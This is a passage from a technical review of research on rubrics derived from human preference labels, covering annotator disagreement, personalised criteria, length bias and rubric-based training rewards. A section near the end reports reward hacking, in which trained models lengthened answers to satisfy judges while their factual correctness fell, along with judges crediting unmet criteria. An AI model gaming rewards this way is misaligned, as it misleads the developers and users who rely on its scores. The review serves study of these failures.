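| Well-formed criteria | A judge can apply each criterion separately | The criteria may have nothing to do with the labels |
| Agreement across judges, runs and wordings | The scores don't depend much on how one obtains them | All the judges may misread a criterion in the same way |
| Higher accuracy on new pairs than without a rubric | The rubric helps this judge predict labels from this dataset | The gain may come from general advice or from a superficial feature |
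| Few successful exploits | This attacker found few weaknesses | Another attacker may find more |
| Match with an expert's rubric | The rubric covers what the expert considers essential | The annotators may have wanted something else |

Only the comparison on new pairs tests whether a rubric helps the judge predict people's preferences, and even that doesn't show whether the improvement came from the labels. AgentEval's results suggest that it often may not. A direct control would be to shuffle the labels, derive a second rubric from the same pairs, and give both rubrics to the same judge. Both rubrics would come from the same model and the same outputs, so a consistent advantage for the first would have to come from the labels.

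Showing that a criterion measures the quality it names requires a different experiment. For the criterion "explains its reasons", one could remove the reasons from an answer while keeping its length and format the same, and check whether the score falls. One could then add words without adding reasons and check that the score doesn't rise.

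## When annotators disagree with one another

A test on new pairs counts every verdict that differs from the label as an error. But if half of the annotators would have chosen the other output, the judge may not be wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, which contains the necklace question, Zhang and colleagues measured how common such pairs are and examined why annotators disagree on them. They used individual annotators' labels from two datasets for which only combined labels had previously been published.

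### What people disagree about

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Its annotators said which output they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each output from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different outputs, unless every preference was slight. By this standard, annotators split on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each output had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

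The team examined 100 split pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
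| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
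| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares are rough. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points.

More than 75% of the splits involved factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than noise. This is probably right, but the classification alone can't establish it. The "errors" in the table are faults in the outputs, and no category covers annotators who clicked the wrong button or didn't read to the end. Someone looking for the cause of the split over the necklace answers will point to length, even if length didn't matter to any annotator. It would be stronger evidence if individual annotators showed the same preferences across many pairs.

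### Reward models and judges from 2024

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models of the time could detect disagreement between annotators. A model that could would give the two outputs closer scores when people disagreed. The team trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured AUC, here the chance that a model rates a random pair on which people disagreed as more divisive than a random pair on which they agreed. Ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

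Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a three-to-one split as a small score difference, but the reward model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people, and these models didn't learn to do that.

A reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each output did better. Its AUC on MultiPref was 0.62, and it predicted individual labels as accurately as the ordinary version. Another design, which predicts the distribution of annotators' scores from 1 to 5, reached an AUC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Such models can flag pairs that need more labels, but they don't identify what people disagree about.

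In these tests, the judge chose a winner instead of calling a tie on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that split annotators, about the same as the 73% on pairs where they agreed. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Lawyers and story readers in 2026

Experts don't necessarily agree with one another more than other annotators do. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks. The prompts asked for intermediate, good or excellent work. When two lawyers compared the same two quality levels for the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time.

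This figure is easy to misread, because the lawyers hardly ever saw the same documents. Claude wrote 50 versions at each level, and only three comparisons overlapped. The lawyers chose the higher level in 66.9% of all comparisons. Two people who each did so independently, with that probability, would agree this often:

0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%

So the lawyers agreed about as often as you would expect from their general preference for the higher level. The remaining choices could be due to different standards, differences between the versions, or chance.

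That general preference may partly be a preference for length, since the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In 300 repeat comparisons, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document with a version longer than the excellent one. Lawyers then chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Written criteria didn't bring the lawyers' judgments closer to the intended order either. When they scored documents with rubrics legal experts had written for each task, the higher-level document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

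*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures disagreement directly, because all the annotators saw the same pairs. Seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from an older or simpler counterpart (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The students chose a winner overall and on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. On average, two students agreed on the overall winner 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of the pairs and another in 37%.

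To find out why, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each student:

P(student *a* prefers story A) = σ( β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅ )

Each *x* records which story the student chose on one quality, and each β measures how strongly that choice predicts the student's overall verdict. Two students' verdicts depended mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others' depended on nearly all the qualities. The researchers suggest that these differences explain much of the disagreement. They call this result exploratory, which is fair because each regression estimates six numbers from 60 pairs.

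Different weights probably don't fully explain the disagreement, because the students also disagreed about the individual qualities. Agreement ranged from 52.1% on narrative complexity to 59.2% on empathy, so most of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same weights. The students may also have picked a winner first and then marked the qualities to match. Disagreement about the qualities limits what a shared rubric with personal weights can achieve, because such a rubric works only if people agree on which output satisfies each criterion.

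The judge in this study showed almost none of the variation. It combined five set-ups of Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers had chosen for how well they matched earlier human ratings of stories. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave the reasoning model's stories 55.2% of their votes. A label-recovery filter that used this judge would probably keep most explanations of the first student's labels and discard many explanations of the second student's.

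### Sixty people who prefer lists and forty who prefer prose

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers that differ only in format. Sixty always prefer the list, and forty always prefer prose. The table shows how accurate the criterion "uses lists" appears, depending on which labels one counts.

| Labels | Accuracy of "uses lists" |
|---|---|
| Every annotator's label | 60% |
| Majority of three random annotators per pair | 65% |
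| Majority of five random annotators per pair | 68% |
| Majority of all 100 annotators | 100% |
| Only the 60 who prefer lists | 100% |
| Only the 40 who prefer prose | 0% |

An accuracy of 60% is normal for a derived criterion. Here, though, it is an average over sixty people who always prefer the list, as the criterion predicts, and forty who never do. A judge that follows the criterion will pick the list every time. Majority voting raises the criterion's measured accuracy without changing anyone's preference.

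The pooled labels would look the same if all 100 annotators mildly preferred the list, each choosing it 60% of the time. A single criterion with a small weight would then suit everyone. Several labels from each person can distinguish the two cases. With ten labels each, the divided group would have sixty people who chose the list every time and forty who never did, while about 90% of the group with a mild preference would choose it between four and eight times. A record of who gave each label is therefore needed to find annotator-specific features, which are properties that predict the labels of some annotators but not others.

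### Separate criteria for users and groups

The simplest remedy is to derive criteria from one person's labels at a time. Findeis and colleagues tried this with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), using GPT-4o and two Chatbot Arena users picked because their preferences differed. They did the same for two groups in PRISM. People in group A came from one region and liked Mistral-7b more than average, while group B came from another region and liked Llama-2-7b less than average. The table gives the percentage of labels that GPT-4o matched, averaged over six runs.

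| Whose labels | No criteria | Own criteria | The other's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 labels) | 83.3 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| User B (9 labels) | 88.9 | 94.4 | 79.6 |
| Group A (30 labels) | 58.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| Group B (80 labels) | 57.1 | 61.5 | 37.9 |

In every row, each person's own criteria work best. The evidence is thin, because the criteria were tested on the same labels they were derived from. User A's gain is about one extra label out of twelve, and user B's is half a label out of nine. The prompt also told the model to write rules specific to the samples and their topics, which makes it easier to fit those labels but harder to predict others.

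In the group results, a criterion could also succeed just by detecting one model's style, because Findeis and colleagues used only pairs in which someone had preferred Mistral-7b for group A, and only pairs in which someone had rejected Llama-2-7b for group B. Group A's criteria mostly favour concise answers, which may reflect Mistral-7b's style more than the annotators' preferences. A fairer test would include the pairs in which group A rejected Mistral-7b and compare the group with other annotators who saw the same models.

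Even accurate group criteria would not match what many people in the group prefer. Suppose the 100 annotators come from two regions of 50 people each, and 40 people in one region and 20 in the other prefer lists to prose. Using lists for everyone would suit 60 people. Using lists for the first region and prose for the second would suit 70, but the other 30 would get the wrong format because of where they live. More than one explanation may also fit a group's labels, and Findeis and colleagues warn that a malicious person could pick the one that supports a prejudice.

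### A personal weight on one feature

Movva and colleagues kept a shared list of features and let the weights vary between people. Their data came from Community Alignment, where many annotators labelled enough conversations for this to be possible. They changed the regression behind WIMHF, their method for naming the differences between outputs, so that each annotator *a* has a personal weight on a feature:

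P(A preferred to B) = σ( α + βₐz + γℓ ), with βₐ drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

As before, *z* is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. A large τ means annotators differ widely in how they respond to the feature.

Using prose instead of lists had the largest τ, at 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. It also had the strongest negative effect in the dataset, yet an estimated 18% of annotators prefer it. A criterion that penalises prose would therefore look safest on the pooled labels but be wrong for almost one annotator in five. This is better evidence that disagreement isn't just noise than classifying split pairs can provide, because random mistakes wouldn't make the same people favour prose repeatedly.

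To see whether personal weights improve predictions, Movva and colleagues first fitted a common model to the half of the annotators with the fewest labels. For each of the others, they estimated a personal weight on prose from one to 16 of that person's conversations and tested it on the rest. Each estimate started from the common weight, so a person with little data stayed close to the average. With 16 conversations, AUC rose by about 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. A personal weight on prose can't change predictions when both answers have the same format.

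Movva and colleagues found that personal weights helped more after only a few conversations if they picked the conversations whose answers differed most in format instead of picking at random. A developer could apply this by asking a new user to compare a few pairs that differ clearly in one respect.

### Criteria from a person's writing or from a community

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a rubric for each user from texts the user wrote, which suits people who have written a lot but labelled nothing. A model reads some of these texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria about style, structure or content. A check then removes any criterion that too few of the texts satisfy. At the strictest setting, a criterion is kept only if all the texts satisfy it. An output's score *S* is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

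Nearly any competent text would satisfy a criterion such as "is grammatical", so consistency alone doesn't make a rubric personal. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the rubric writer to tell the user's own text from imitations by other personalised models. The training reward includes this product over all the imitations:

Γ = product of σ( κ [ S(user's text) − S(imitation) ] )

Here κ sets how sharply the result depends on the difference. If a rubric gives the user's text and an imitation the same score, that imitation contributes only 0.5, so the rubric writer gains nothing from criteria that both texts meet.

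This contrast is more demanding than the one in most preference pairs, where one output may simply be worse. But people don't always want to read the kind of text they would write. Someone who writes short, blunt emails may still want detailed answers about a medical diagnosis. These rubrics are better suited to writing on the user's behalf than to answering the user's questions.

Labels can also come from people who don't know enough about the subject. An annotator who has never seen a snake boat from Kerala can choose the more attractive of two pictures, but not reliably the more accurate one. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked people who knew the subject to help write the criteria. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with current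 and former residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India. Each group discussed two objects. Across the groups, these included the guide cane, the snake boat and the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music. The researchers then explored whether a VLM could apply the rubrics to new images.

Community members decided what a suitable picture should show, and the researchers worked out how to score it. This approach settles whose judgment counts before anyone scores an image, whereas with pooled labels that depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. It takes a lot of work for each object, and members of a community can disagree too. Johnson and colleagues treat the participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their background.

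### Explaining both sides of a split

ICAI, AutoRule and AutoRubric-T2I all ask a model to explain one label per pair. When annotators split on a pair, one could instead tell the model that some of them chose each output and ask for the best reason on each side. With no single rejected output, the model couldn't just look for faults in it. For the necklace question, the model might propose that some people want factors to weigh, while others want a short answer that leaves the choice to them.

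The annotators' other labels could test these two hypothesized reasons. If one person chose an answer because it gave factors to weigh, that criterion should predict their labels on other pairs better than it predicts the labels of someone who chose the short answer. If it predicts both people's labels equally well, they probably disagreed for another reason. A criterion that passes could enter the rubric with a condition, such as "for users who want help deciding", or with a weight that varies by person. The test needs several labels from each annotator and a record of who gave them.

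### Objections to personal criteria

Most annotators give too few labels to support criteria of their own. An annotator who prefers prose might choose it only 70% of the time, because other things matter too. After five pairs that differ in format, there is an 84% chance that most of that person's choices favor prose. Reaching 95% takes 15 such pairs, or 75 labels if only one pair in five differs in format. Testing many criteria at once also makes errors more likely, because with so few labels some criteria will fit by luck. Movva and colleagues guard against this by starting from the average weight, but this treats people with few labels much like everyone else.

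An annotator can also be consistent in a habit that isn't worth following. False or broken outputs played a part in 14% to 24% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified. An annotator who never checks facts will regularly choose fluent but wrong answers, and a personal rubric would record this as a preference. More labels from the same annotator would only confirm the pattern. A researcher could instead point out the error and ask whether the annotator still prefers the answer. An annotator who then switches wanted a correct answer all along, but one who still chooses prose over a list after seeing what the list contains really does prefer prose.

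Personal criteria may also reinforce what a user already believes. If someone tends to choose answers that agree with their politics, a rubric derived from their choices will reward agreement, and a model trained on it will offer them fewer reasons to reconsider. Movva and colleagues therefore propose personalising only low-risk features, such as format, and keeping the common weights for political ones. This is possible because the features are named, so a developer can see what each weight controls. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a whole reward model to each user may predict choices better, but this gives the developer no simple way to leave politics out.

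## Spurious features, and criteria used as training rewards

A spurious feature predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't part of the quality the evaluation should measure. Length is the most commonly suspected example. A regression can hold length constant, as WIMHF's does, but that doesn't explain why annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and the right way to handle length depends on the reason.

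### Three reasons why length predicts labels

Suppose longer answers win 70% of the pairs in a dataset. Length may accompany quality, since an answer that covers four relevant factors usually needs more words than one that covers two. Annotators may also like long answers regardless of quality. Or the pattern may come from how the pairs were built, as in JudgmentBench, where a criterion that measured only length would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly.

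A criterion that tracks nothing but length is 70% accurate in all three cases. Telling them apart takes new comparisons.

| Why longer answers win | An answer against the same answer padded with repetition | New pairs built in a different way |
|---|---|---|
| Length accompanies quality | Annotators don't prefer the padded version | Longer answers still tend to win |
| Annotators like length | Annotators prefer the padded version | Longer answers still tend to win |
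| The pairs were built that way | Annotators don't prefer the padded version | The advantage disappears |

Real datasets can mix all three. In JudgmentBench, the repeat comparisons with lengthened documents suggest that the lawyers also responded to length itself.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the rubric's purpose. If annotators really prefer longer responses, length belongs in a rubric meant to predict their choices, but not in one meant to measure correctness. A preference that is only an artefact of the pairs is misleading for either purpose.

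### From a shallow difference to a respectable criterion

A model that has to explain why a long answer won will rarely write "longer is better". It will more likely call the answer thorough, or well organised if it has headings. These words describe qualities that people value, and they fit all three cases equally well. A judge asked to score thoroughness may then reward length, as in the earlier example of "explains its reasons".

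AutoRubric-T2I may include a rubric that rewards spurious features. Kao and colleagues warn that image reward models give too much credit to bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. Yet in the rubric their method derived from HPDv3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, realistic and sophisticated lighting has the highest weight, 1.52, and sharp, high-resolution images have the third-highest, 1.05. The four criteria that check for the objects or descriptors in the prompt have a combined weight of 1.40, less than lighting alone.

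These weights don't prove that the rubric is wrong. The lighting criterion refers partly to lighting that the prompt specifies, and annotators may care about that. But newer image generators probably produce better lighting and make fewer other mistakes, so lighting could predict labels only because it indicates which generator made the picture.

### Testing a criterion by editing answers

Small edits to an answer can show whether meeting a criterion improves the answer. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use such edits to decide which criteria to keep. They write rubrics from the user's request alone, but their test would also work on criteria derived from preference labels.

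Each proposed criterion goes through two tests. In the first, which could be called the removal test, a model writes a good answer that satisfies the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that violates it. In the second, the addition test, a model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that satisfies it. In each test, a second model, the comparator, sees the request and the two answers but not the criterion. The criterion is kept only if the comparator prefers the satisfying answer in both tests.

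The removal test alone is too lenient. Suppose the request is to pick the prime number from 21, 27, 29 and 33, and the proposed criterion is that the answer must check the options in at least two steps. Removing the steps from a good answer leaves only "29", with no justification, so the comparator prefers the original and the criterion passes. The addition test starts from an answer that explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the result is a tie and the criterion fails.

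"Thorough" could pass the removal test in the same way, because shortening a long answer often removes useful content along with the words. The addition test adds words to a good short answer and checks whether they improve it.

Yang and colleagues evaluated the method on RM-Bench, where each correct and each faulty answer appears in three styles (concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown), which makes style a spurious feature. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics and ran the tests, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the benchmark answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ties counted as half right.

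| How the rubric was made | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one step | 63.0 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 86.1 |
| Removal test only | 63.9 | 85.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 |
| Addition test only | 65.0 | 87.6 | 69.0 | 87.2 |
| Both tests | 68.0 | 91.3 | 69.7 | 89.6 |

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the correct answer concise and gave the faulty one more detail or Markdown. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety. It fell less with rubrics made using both tests, and stayed higher than with the one-step rubrics or those made without the addition test. Some of this resistance comes from instructions rather than the tests. The researchers told the comparator that length, detail and formatting aren't benefits in themselves, and told the model proposing criteria not to require them unless the task does. The experiment also compared rubrics only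 with each other, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1-mini would do without one.

That instruction is harmless on RM-Bench, where the faulty answer is wrong however it looks. Using it on ordinary preference data would mean assuming that annotators who like lists are mistaken. A developer could avoid this assumption by having annotators compare the edited answers. If they prefer the version with a list when the content is the same, they like the list itself, and the developer can decide openly whether to reward lists.

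### Training a judge to look for the right differences

Another remedy is to train the judge itself to ignore superficial differences. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to compare two answers in four stages. The judge lists the differences between them, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, checks both answers against each criterion, and picks a winner. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

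The training examples come from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. When this model writes the criteria, it is given the request and the list of differences but not the answers, so it can't base a criterion on a feature missing from the list. It isn't given the preference label either. The label is used afterwards to remove examples in which the larger model's choice disagrees with it. The material differences and criteria in the remaining examples become the reference evidence for a second stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning.

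In this stage, the reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) × (matching score ÷ number of reference items)

Suppose the reference evidence has five items, and the judge's stated reasons fully match two and half-match a third. The matching score is 2.5 out of 5, so a correct verdict gets a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one gets nothing. Each reason can match only one reference item, so a vague remark can't get credit several times. Because there are five reference items, only the first five reasons count, so the judge can't gain by listing dozens of differences.

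Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the reward at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. They use "spurious correctness" to mean correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match the reference evidence.

| Training of the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| + reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
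| + rewards for verdict and reasons added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| + product, without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 |
| + product, without the limit on reasons | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 |
| + full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge better on RewardBench but worse on RM-Bench, where style can favour the faulty answer. The judge still wrote differences and criteria before each verdict, but its reasons matched the reference evidence much less often.

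The fall in spurious correctness is less convincing than it looks, because it depends on model-written reference evidence and the full reward trains the judge to match evidence of that kind. In a separate test on HelpSteer3, human annotators agreed on the labels, but Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference evidence explaining them. The RM-Bench result doesn't depend on such evidence, so it better supports the claim that the judge relies less on style.

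RightDiff's instructions also define what counts as superficial. If annotators chose an answer only for its layout, the larger model would often pick the other one, and the filter would then drop the pair. This may explain why the trained 8B judge scored higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench's hard chat pairs (82.6% against 76.1%) but lower on the ordinary chat pairs (89.4% against 96.1%). Style may be a useful clue on the ordinary pairs, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

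### Gains from training on derived criteria

When a judge uses a rubric to compare existing outputs, a spurious feature causes errors only on pairs where it conflicts with quality. Using the rubric as a training reward is riskier, because the model learns to produce outputs that score highly, and an easy way of raising the score is rewarded as much as real improvement.

Kao and colleagues used their rubrics to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. Each image's reward *r* is its weighted rubric score, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Training then uses the image's advantage over the rest of its group:

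advantage = ( r − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The rubric's weights stay fixed during training. The table compares this reward with two others on benchmarks that test how well images follow short and long prompts.

| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
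|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 reward model | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule criteria, equal weights | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I rubric from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on the derived rubric gives the best overall score in every column. On short TIIF prompts, the resulting generator scores 6.3 points higher than the untrained one and 2.8 points higher than the one trained on HPSv3. Training on HPSv3 lowered both UniGenBench++ scores. The two pictures for the chef's hat prompt also came from generators trained on rewards of this kind. The picture with a person who wasn't in the prompt came from a generator trained on HPSv3's score for 500 steps.

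However, in three of the four columns, AutoRule's criteria come within 0.7 points of the full method, so the selection and weighting contribute little there. The comparison also lacks a generator trained with Qwen3-VL-8B judging without criteria, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from having criteria at all.

Kao and colleagues then asked 30 graduate students to pick the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the untrained generator and from generators trained with a reward model, with AutoRule and with AutoRubric-T2I. The students chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points, is roughly what 600 independent choices would give. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only 20 prompts, but the lead is too large to be due to chance alone. The instructions told students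 to concentrate on whether the image showed the requested objects, attributes and arrangement, so the result mainly measures how well the images followed the prompts.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses a simpler reward. The generator makes two images, and the judge, with the merged rubric in its prompt, picks one. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one, regardless of how close the comparison was. The judge's preference for one position probably does limited harm here, because both images come from the same generator. If their order is random, the preference adds noise but doesn't push the generator in any direction.

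With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects. The score rose to 0.78 with GPT-5 as the judge and to 0.74 with Qwen3-VL-8B. The gains on image editing were much smaller. With Gemini, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 rose from 7.54 to 7.85 on GEdit-Bench and from 4.35 to 4.43 on ImgEdit.

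The GenEval gain is hard to attribute to the rubric. GenEval measures whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and Gemini's merged rubric has no theme about that. The judge may have rewarded pictures with the right objects based on the prompt alone. Training with the same judge and no rubric would show whether the rubric contributed to the gain, but the main results don't include that control.

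In some text results, correcting for length removed about half of the apparent gain. Chen and colleagues used their 8B judge, which was trained to ignore length, to choose training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 13.6 points, but by only 6.3 after the benchmark's correction for length. With Skywork, an ordinary reward model, the gains were 11.3 and 5.3 points, so the 8B judge gave the larger corrected gain. Rubrics from Yang and colleagues gave the same model gains of 19.3 points before the correction and 9.5 after it.

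### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward should measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens with rubrics. The judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

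Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using a single judge to supply the reward. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training, then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

To measure the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

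The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave full credit for part of a compound criterion, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted content on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. For example, if a criterion required a recommendation and the reason for it, a judge might accept the recommendation alone. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors.

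A better judge didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model's answers were about 5,800 characters long, up from about 2,100 for the original model.

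The rubrics' contents suggest why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria into those that require an answer to include something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that require it to avoid errors or unwanted content.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Something must be absent | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
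| – No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| – No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The combined figure for the second type hides a small improvement on incorrect statements and a larger decline on forbidden content. Despite this improvement, the number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew longer and made more claims.

With these weights, avoiding faults hardly affects the reward. The gains on the first type of criterion added about 13.4 points to the total score. If the trained model had failed every criterion of the second type, it would have subtracted only 4.4 points, and the total would still have risen by about nine.

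Mahmoud and colleagues call the second comparison "rubric-free", but the judges still had instructions to rate five general qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The evidence is also limited because no human judges made this comparison and each configuration had only one training run.

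### What carries over to derived rubrics

The rubrics in this experiment come from RubricHub, a collection that models generated from prompts and reference answers, not from preferences. Rubrics derived from preferences may therefore not have the same 90% share of criteria about presence. A rejected output can reveal faults that a reference answer doesn't contain, as in the *CDRRM* example where the generator wrote a rule against answers that break off mid-sentence.

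The judge's errors carry over to automatically derived criteria. A judge that counts a compound criterion as met when an answer satisfies only half of it will do so wherever the criterion came from, and training will favour answers that benefit from this error.

Rubrics can also be incomplete, because many methods derive criteria by asking what made the chosen output better, which encourages criteria about things that output contains. The HPDv3 rubric for Qwen3-VL-8B has 19 criteria. Several penalise missing objects and visual defects, but none forbids adding something the prompt didn't request, so the unrequested person in the chef's hat picture wouldn't clearly violate any of them.

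Even criteria written by careful human authors have some of the imbalance. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight is on things an answer should include. The same trained model improved on those criteria and scored about the same as before on the others. Judges without the rubrics again rated its answers lower overall, but by only 0.24 points.

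Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that doesn't need a panel of judges. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and compare how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [ log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric) ]

They calculate this per token, the unit of text a model processes. A gap near zero means that the model answers much as it would if it could read the rubric. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing midway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could stop training at that point. However, a stalled gap only indicates that the model has stopped learning the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric omits.

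### Whether people can read and delete a bad criterion

The usual reply to these worries is that developers can read and delete a written criterion, which they can't do with a reward model's score. Kao and colleagues make this case for their own rubrics, and some of their criteria support it. One explicitly puts atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts, so its fault is easy to see. Two others in the same rubric also excuse an image from following parts of the prompt if it is technically better. Together, these three criteria carry about a fifth of the total weight. A developer who wants images that match their prompts could find and delete them in a few minutes. In other work, Movva and colleagues noticed the preference against refusals in LMArena and successfully corrected it by reversing the labels behind it.

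Deleting a criterion doesn't always remove its influence. Suppose two criteria give every image the same score. If a developer deletes one and refits the weights, the other takes on the combined weight of both and no verdict changes. Real criteria overlap less, but if HPDv3's labels favour attractive images over accurate ones, refitting after the deletion would probably shift weight to lighting and sharpness. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the old weights or change the labels.

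Recognising the bad criterion is a more serious difficulty. Yang and colleagues took existing rubrics from three benchmarks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro add one harmful but plausible criterion to a copy of each. Two other models then judged which rubric was better, either by reading both or by comparing answers written to satisfy them. The table gives the percentage they got right, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 50%.

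| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72 | 84 | 36 | 77 |
| HealthBench | 40 | 91 | 15 | 76 |
| ResearchQA | 38 | 73 | 34 | 65 |

In five of the six cases, a model that read the rubrics did worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the harmful rubric was also longer, so it may have looked more complete. That would be the same confusion of length with quality, but in judging rubrics.

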